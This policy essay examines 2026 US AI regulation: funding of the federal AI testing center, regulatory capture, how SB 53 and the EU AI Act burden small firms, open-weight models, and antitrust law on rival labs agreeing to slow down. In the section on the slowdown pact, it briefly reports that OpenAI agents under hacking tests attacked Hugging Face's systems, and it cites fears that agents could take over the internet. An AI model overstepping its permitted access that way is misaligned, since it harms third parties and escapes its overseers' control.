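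The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes part of a government loan and so puts the center's 2026 funding nearer $15 million. It estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The administration has requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

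Pay is another obstacle. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and expects senior researchers to need more. Each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. In September 2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

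NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains that the center relies on voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The center cannot order a lab to do anything. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the officials President Trump chose to lead AI policy, has no statutory authority either, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

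Britain also set up its AI Security Institute without legal powers, but gave it far more money. By 2025 the institute had over 100 technical staff and was advertising salaries of up to £145,000. The top of the American scale pays roughly the same, so the British advantage is mostly in how many people the institute can hire.

The EU has taken the opposite approach from both. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, on ordinary European Commission pay grades, and only some of them work on frontier models. But since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. It is too early to tell whether the office has enough experts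 to use these powers well.

### Which of these failures have appeared in AI policy?

Regulators' lack of knowledge is well documented. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better at cyberattacks than earlier models, the White House had to put together a task force in a hurry. According to IFP, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later, although experts had been warning of such models for over a year. The government needed more information, but it also needed to be able to act on the warnings it already had.

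Political control of technical work is also documented, at least in the United States. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the testing center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In June a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, citing trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more influence and money, but critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to please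 the industry.

That would be corrosive capture, but the evidence does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Wei and colleagues list an underfunded agency among the possible results of capture, and the American center is underfunded. But they would call it capture only if industry had caused the underfunding, and OpenAI has publicly asked for the center to have more money and support. A lab might still prefer a well-funded center with no powers to a regulator that could fine it. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the evaluations to stop.

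Other failures are still predictions based on other industries. Wolf expected agencies to grow larger than their task required, but the American center is too small for its task. Collingridge's worry about entrenchment is hard to test because the main AI laws are too new for anyone to know how difficult they will be to change.

Blame asymmetry has had little chance to appear, since the American and British testers have no power to hold back a model and so cannot be blamed for delaying one. If a legislature gave an agency that power, the drug regulator's experience would become much more relevant. But the agency might not face the same pressure toward caution. Patients who die waiting for a medicine are hard to identify, while an AI company whose product is stuck in review knows what it has lost and can afford to lobby Congress.

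## Do AI safety rules protect large firms from smaller ones?

A safety rule can protect large firms even if none of them lobbied for it, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. California and New York avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller developers from the main duties in their AI laws. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, and critics who accuse leading labs of wanting protection have a better case on that issue.

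### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on staff, audits and reports. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. If both would otherwise have kept 15% of their revenue as profit, the large company still keeps 14.9%, while the small one loses 5% and must raise prices, find more investors or close. The cost is also an entry barrier, which protects existing firms by keeping some founders from ever starting new ones.

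The large company may even come out ahead. Suppose the rule drives out two rivals with revenue of $50 million each, and the large company wins half of their business, or $50 million in revenue. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving customers, it gains $20 million in profit, twice what it pays to comply. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company could therefore rationally support an expensive rule that did nothing for safety.

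Some costs do grow with a company's size. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would take $10 million from the large company and $50,000 from the small one, and neither would gain an advantage. Delay is harder to classify. A large lab loses more sales if it has to wait three months for approval, but a start-up might run out of cash.

There are few good estimates of what AI rules cost. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Their estimate was for "high-risk" products, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for California's SB 53. The $10 million in the example is probably too high for that law, which mostly requires documents that the leading labs were already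 writing.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence comes from an older law that drew similar criticism, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, and restricts how companies collect, use and share personal data. It applies to small companies as well as large ones, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

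Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors, and many of these vendors handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) measured how the GDPR changed websites' choice of vendors. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 leading websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the law took effect, websites had cut their links to vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. In advertising, links fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

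Small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, not simply because they could not afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems like a smaller legal risk. Similarly, a bank that is responsible for the AI software it uses might choose a famous lab over an unknown one, even if the law exempts the unknown lab from every duty.

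By the end of 2018, the total number of links and overall concentration had returned to their levels from before the law, but advertising still had 6% fewer links and 6% more concentration. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and that growth could hide lasting damage. Regulators also did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so many sites may have decided that the law was safe to ignore. The data show which vendors had customers but not what they charged.

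Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a little European business could expose a company to a large penalty. The EU's AI Act calculates its fines in a similar way, which might lead a developer with few European customers to keep its models out of Europe.

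Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little at first. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps, or 13% if apps were much closer substitutes than the data suggested.

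In a 2022 critique from the University of Oxford, researchers replied that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. The number of apps in the store fell by more than 116,000 in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had found that apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either the law or Google's removals could explain the difference.

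The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it was about as large on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. Still, there was no unaffected group to compare with. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, but so did 38% to 50% of those from countries such as India and Japan. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have affected the whole industry.

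Both studies make it plausible that a rule covering all firms shifts business towards large firms or discourages new firms. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI laws, because those laws do not cover most small firms.

### Exempting small firms

A coverage threshold is the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. If the $10 million rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the company with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing, and no company would pay more than 2% of its revenue.

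A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report more information to the Labour Ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated the cost of the rules by comparing the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth one they would have expected without them. For a firm above the threshold, it was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

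The losses spread beyond the firms that stopped at 49 employees. Larger firms hired fewer people because each employee cost more, which reduced the demand for workers and held down wages. Small firms gained because they paid lower wages and escaped the duties, while large firms lost and workers lost most. Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of French GDP, but only 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely, so much of the loss came from the way French wages are set.

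A rule with a threshold burdens large firms and helps small ones, and the waste comes from keeping good companies too small. This French result is almost the opposite of what critics of AI regulation predict.

AI companies have less reason than French manufacturers to stay below a regulatory threshold, because they can grow past it faster. If complying with a rule costs a developer $10 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million, and it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, it needs another $25 million in revenue to cover the cost. It would be better off stopping at $500 million than growing to anything below $525 million. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would get through that range in less than a month, while a French manufacturer might spend years near 50 employees.

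A more serious problem is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab with $3 billion from investors and no product yet could train a frontier model without any revenue. It might also be unable to pay damages for the harm it caused, and so have less reason to be careful than the companies the rule covers. California's legislators recognised part of this problem when they wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

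Computing power is a better guide to what a model can do, but as chip prices fall, a fixed threshold covers cheaper and cheaper models. It also misses small models that have learned dangerous skills by training on a larger model's answers.

### Which developers the AI laws cover

Legislators have combined these measures in different ways:

| Law | Computing power used in training (operations) | Money | Status |
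|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Replaced before taking effect |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force from January 2027 |
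| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener used SB 53 to try to step back from direct mandates and rely on disclosure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York then moved the same way. The final version of its law adopts California's definition of which models are covered, according to the policy tracker MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

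A rough calculation shows which companies could cross these thresholds. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A $10 million compliance bill would add 7% to that cost, which a company that can pay for the training can also afford. But 10^25 operations cost only $14 million, so the same bill would add about 70%.

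The EU's threshold is more likely than California's to burden smaller developers and so favour large firms. The AI Act has no revenue test for these duties, so a European start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same basic obligations as Google. Complying may cost far less than $10 million, however, and a start-up can share tests and templates with others.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI labs

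In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how some regulations win support. Baptists favoured the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also made the bootleggers money.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this account to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading labs as the bootleggers. People in the industry may sincerely share the advocates' fears, but the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms more. The leading labs also have reason to want protection, because rivals have been catching up and prices have been falling. This theory is better than a simple accusation of bad faith, but it predicts only what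 labs might want. Finding out whether they got it requires looking at the rules.

Critics first made the charge against OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the development of large AI models. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, called the proposal a set of barriers to entry and considered regulatory capture almost inevitable. A licensing requirement deserves more suspicion than a duty to publish reports, because an agency can refuse to grant a licence. The Civil Aeronautics Board used a similar power to keep new airlines out for decades.

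Anthropic has since become the main target of this criticism. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason responded with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. Amodei had actually asked for a federal transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until there was one.

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, makes a fuller version of the charge in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He compares Amodei to a maker of patented drugs who designs an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to get through. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests. He adds that a ten-person start-up cannot staff a complex compliance programme,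 but this does not apply to SB 53, because such a company is very unlikely to spend $140 million on training a model. His argument about the cost of testing is stronger, but it depends on which models need testing and who pays.

Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, links Anthropic's motive for wanting regulation to its finances. She argues that the company cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Supporters of regulation can also be suspicious of large AI firms' involvement. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

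Companies also oppose rules out of self-interest. A start-up that could not pass a safety test has as much reason to call it "regulatory capture" as a lab that could pass has to call it essential. While Altman was calling for regulation in public, OpenAI lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

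If industry pressure distorted SB 53, it did so mainly by weakening the law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helps medium-sized developers, and dropping the audits helps the largest ones, which would have had to pay for them.

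### Amodei's reply

In an August 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei rejected the view that regulation always means capture. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

His examples included the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and the testing process Anthropic has proposed to the government, in which frontier models face stricter tests than models behind the frontier. He also cited "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to slow development. Anthropic's preferred version would limit only the best models, which he thinks would hurt the leading labs and help challengers, including those with open weights.

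His description of SB 53 is mostly right but goes too far. He wrote that the law's threshold "completely" exempts smaller companies, and gave the figure as $500 million. The text of the statute, which Georgetown University's tracker of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two levels. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must:

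- publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who work on such risks for reporting serious dangers, and inform them of their rights.

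These duties are light. The expensive ones, such as writing and following a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, apply only to large developers, as do the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An employee could still sue a smaller developer for retaliation. So a lab with $50 million in revenue and a very large model is not completely exempt, but it would probably pay a small fraction of $10 million.

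Amodei is right in practice for most start-ups. A company that adapts someone else's model does not appear to count as a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them extra compliance burdens. He gives no figures, but the complaint is plausible. A large customer may write the law's requirements into its contracts with every supplier, and investors may expect a growing company to prepare for duties it does not yet have.

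The claim that these rules hurt the leading labs also needs qualifying. The legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported enough. A lab that already does most of what SB 53 requires spends little extra to comply, while a careless rival has to spend money to catch up. Anthropic might therefore gain an advantage over other large companies without harming any small ones, and the public might gain too.

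Limiting only the best models would have mixed effects on competition. Challengers could catch up, so the leaders could no longer charge a premium for being far ahead. But challengers also couldn't overtake the leaders, as Anthropic did when it won so much business from OpenAI. A leader with loyal customers and long contracts might be content with a limit that kept rivals from offering a better model.

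None of this proves Amodei's motives, and Carpenter and Moss would not accept a charge of capture without evidence of intent. The exemptions in SB 53 are strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic supported that law to crush small companies. They are much weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants for open-weight models.

### Open-weight developers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer may earn very little from it, so a revenue threshold could exempt the developer from most duties. But any remaining duty to control the model after release could be impossible to meet, because the developer cannot monitor, correct or switch off copies on other people's computers.

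SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. After open-weight developers protested, legislators limited that duty to copies under a developer's own control. The developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing a catastrophe, even after someone else had modified it cheaply.

SB 53 is much easier on open-weight developers. Under its definitions, letting others copy and modify a model counts as an ordinary release, so the developer has to publish the usual report. The framework that large developers must write has to cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but not released ones. The law does not prevent anyone from publishing a model.

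A rule that blocks dangerous models could protect large firms from smaller ones, even if its wording treats every company alike. Suppose a regulator blocks any model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Two labs build identical models, and without safeguards each model has a 0.5% chance of causing one. One lab keeps its model on its own servers, filters requests and bans suspicious users, which cuts the chance to 0.05%. The other wants to publish its weights, but anyone who downloads them can remove the filters, so the chance stays at 0.5% and the regulator blocks the release.

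The regulator should block the open model only if the expected harm exceeds what the public would lose. The expected harm is $500 million. If publishing the model would be worth $2 billion to people who could not otherwise get one like it, blocking it is a mistake. If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the expected harm would be $5 billion, and the regulator should block it. A closed lab would gain from the block in both cases, so its profit is not evidence of whether the decision was correct. For real models, nobody knows these probabilities well enough to do the calculation with confidence.

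David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected in July 2026 to labelling Chinese open-weight models as products of stolen intellectual property, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. He argued that doing so would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and accused Anthropic of not wanting "to have the competition". He pointed out that the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built products on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and that developers can run such models on their own machines without sending data to China.

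Sacks is right that American companies could suffer. A label could hurt them even if it banned nothing. Websites dropped small vendors when the GDPR made them nervous, and a cautious company might likewise drop a supplier whose product was built on a "tainted" model. Anthropic would gain if those customers moved to Claude. But it also has a legitimate complaint if a rival copied its model's answers in breach of its terms, as it has accused one Chinese company of doing. Preventing such copying could protect the incentive to develop new models, but that is a question of intellectual property, separate from whether a model is dangerous.

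Amodei supports testing open-weight models when they get close to the frontier and allowing them otherwise, which is narrower than a ban. Officials could often learn from closed models what a given level of ability makes possible before an open model reaches it. But the rule would apply at the point when an open model was about to become a serious competitor, and a developer whose model failed the test could not fix the problem by filtering requests on its own servers. It would have to make the model itself safer, delay publication or keep the weights private.

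## Should rival labs be allowed to agree to slow down?

An agreement between AI labs to slow down could make everyone safer, or it could save the labs money at their customers' expense. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly backed slower development. Within a week, four subscribers sued the companies for breaking antitrust law. The labs feared a race that endangers outsiders, while the subscribers feared that rivals would stop competing, and both are real market failures.

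### Why a truce looks like a cartel

Suppose two labs share $10 billion in profit. If they improve their models at the same pace, each gets $5 billion. If only one races ahead, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Racing costs a lab an extra $2 billion in computing. One lab's profit is then:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | $5 billion | $2 billion |
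| Lab races | $6 billion | $3 billion |

Each lab earns $1 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore race and earn $3 billion each, although they would earn $5 billion each if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding agreement to slow down would earn each lab an extra $2 billion.

Whether the agreement benefits the public depends on figures that are not in the table. Suppose slower progress costs customers $6 billion. If racing endangers nobody, the agreement saves the labs $4 billion in total but leaves society $2 billion worse off, so it is just a cartel. If racing instead creates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion, the agreement prevents $10 billion of expected harm and leaves society $8 billion better off. The labs gain the same amount in both cases, so their support for a slowdown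 is poor evidence that it would benefit society.

Some people doubt that the labs are trapped. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the idea of a slowdown. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought the leading American labs felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thought the situation was so dangerous that a lab should stop even if alone, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow.

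In the table, a lab gains only $1 billion by racing. If its managers expected accidents from racing to cost the lab itself more than that, they would slow down without an agreement. Irving still considered industry coordination much better than one lab stopping, and thought federal law could be even better.

### What antitrust law permits

The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiffs to show first that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiffs can still win if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

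An agreement on the pace of research does not clearly fall into either category. But even under the rule of reason, courts would leave out the benefit that makes a slowdown worthwhile, because they count only benefits to competition, and the $10 billion in the example is a benefit to people outside the market.

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe buildings. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to consider whether competition was good or bad in this case, because Congress had already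 decided in favour of it. Under that reasoning, an industry that believes competition is dangerous has to make its case to Congress rather than the courts.

The engineers' argument closely resembles the argument for pacing AI. The engineers had a weak case on the facts, since their ban covered simple projects as well as risky ones. A narrower agreement might do better in court, but its defenders would still have to show that it helps competition.

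Some safety agreements can pass that test. An agreement to measure safety in the same way, for example, would let buyers compare the labs' models. Labs can also warn one another about an attempted theft without competing any less for customers. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A joint promise not to release better models for six months is much harder to defend, because buyers would get less and learn nothing new.

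Carmakers have given regulators reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals to slow down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices only on a common date. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that would have protected outsiders, rather than price fixing. An agreement to slow AI research could similarly delay research that makes AI safer.

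### From the July letter to the September essay

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Mowshowitz explains that the employees wanted the ability to slow development later, not an immediate pause.

Some senators were already working on the antitrust problem. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would exempt labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress had not enacted an exemption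 when the subscribers sued in September. Even the July bill might not have protected a slowdown, because agreeing on a pace goes well beyond sharing information about threats.

During the summer, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a group of them attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei (2026) feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

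Amodei published the essay on September 12 and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

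The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei recognised this and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support that day.

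Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

The evaluators in Amodei's first step would make an agreement more credible. In the example, a lab that raced in secret while its rival slowed down would gain $1 billion, so each lab needs a way to check on the other. Cartels have the same problem, and George Stigler argued in 1964 that they often break down because members cannot detect one another's secret price cuts. Evaluators who could confirm that every lab was keeping to a safety limit could also, in effect, police a cartel.

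In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators would be independent enough to police anything. He believes Amodei is genuinely concerned but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, about twice the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, so an evaluator on a much lower salary would soon want to work for the lab. This is a good objection to evaluators whom a lab can dismiss, but it would be weaker if the law required labs to give them access and someone other than the lab paid them.

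### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on September 18. They want to represent paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, and seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains that the plaintiffs suing the three labs complain that the product improved too slowly while its price stayed the same. Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain about a price increase. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and competition would have produced improvements worth another $2 a month to each customer. For every 10 million subscribers, the loss would be $20 million a month, which antitrust law would triple to $60 million in damages. The theory makes economic sense, but a court would have to estimate the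 value of models that nobody built.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the antitrust risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The request is weak evidence of guilt, since a careful company would also ask for permission. Going ahead without a waiver looks worse, though that depends on what the companies did.

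To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, not just a shared opinion. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which promised nothing. Levine reports that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, letting in evaluators, but a lab can do that whatever its rivals do. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the companies, not including SpaceXAI, were in contact. They may have done nothing wrong if they discussed how to test models, but discussing release dates could be a serious problem.

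The plaintiffs also admit that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product when they sued. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then kept taking the lead from one another in October and November, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would have been faster without an agreement.

As of October 3, none of the four defendants had responded to the complaint; their responses were due on October 14 and 15. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four subscribers can represent everyone else. The first case conference is on December 23.

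The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption. They could hardly win on that point, because the Supreme Court has allowed rivals to lobby government together since 1961. Labs can therefore jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

### The government's refusal and the November proposal

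Few people in Washington wanted to help. President Trump rejected the call for regulation and wondered why executives would ask for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Republican senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies could sincerely ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent if a lab thinks it needs both, but Ferguson is right that an exemption would reduce the government's control over the labs.

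AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. The label does not fit a purely voluntary slowdown very well, because a lab outside the agreement could continue at full speed and catch up. It fits better if the members also write standards that governments or large customers then require everyone to meet.

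Any private agreement is vulnerable to developers who don't join it. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American labs, which agree to work at half speed. The Americans then make half a month's progress each month while the Chinese developer makes a whole month's, so it catches up in a year. It might take longer if the Chinese developer learns mostly by copying American models, since there would be less to copy. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, which limits how long or how far American labs could slow down without China.

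On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in six has a perplexity of 6.

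Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A limit on one measure of ability may change how labs race without slowing them down much, just as airlines competed on meals when the Civil Aeronautics Board stopped them from cutting fares.

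The proposal is easier to defend on safety grounds than a fixed timetable, because a lab that develops better safeguards can move ahead sooner, which gives labs a reason to compete on safety. But the proposal is still an agreement between rivals about how good their products may be, and the subscribers' lawyers could cite it as further evidence.

### Four ways to make a slowdown lawful

An exemption passed by Congress could protect labs from private lawsuits as well as from the government. Congress created one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Hammond would prefer an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president invite competitors to cooperate for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful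 to competition would work. Hammond's proposed consortium would share safety practices, pay for independent tests and enforce coordinated delays. It would need the president's support, which this administration has shown little sign of offering.

Even a narrow exemption might have wide effects. Suppose Lab A tells Lab B that its next model needs three more months of safety work. Lab B now knows it can delay its own release or a price cut without losing customers to Lab A. The labs have reduced competition without agreeing to anything, even if both acted in good faith.

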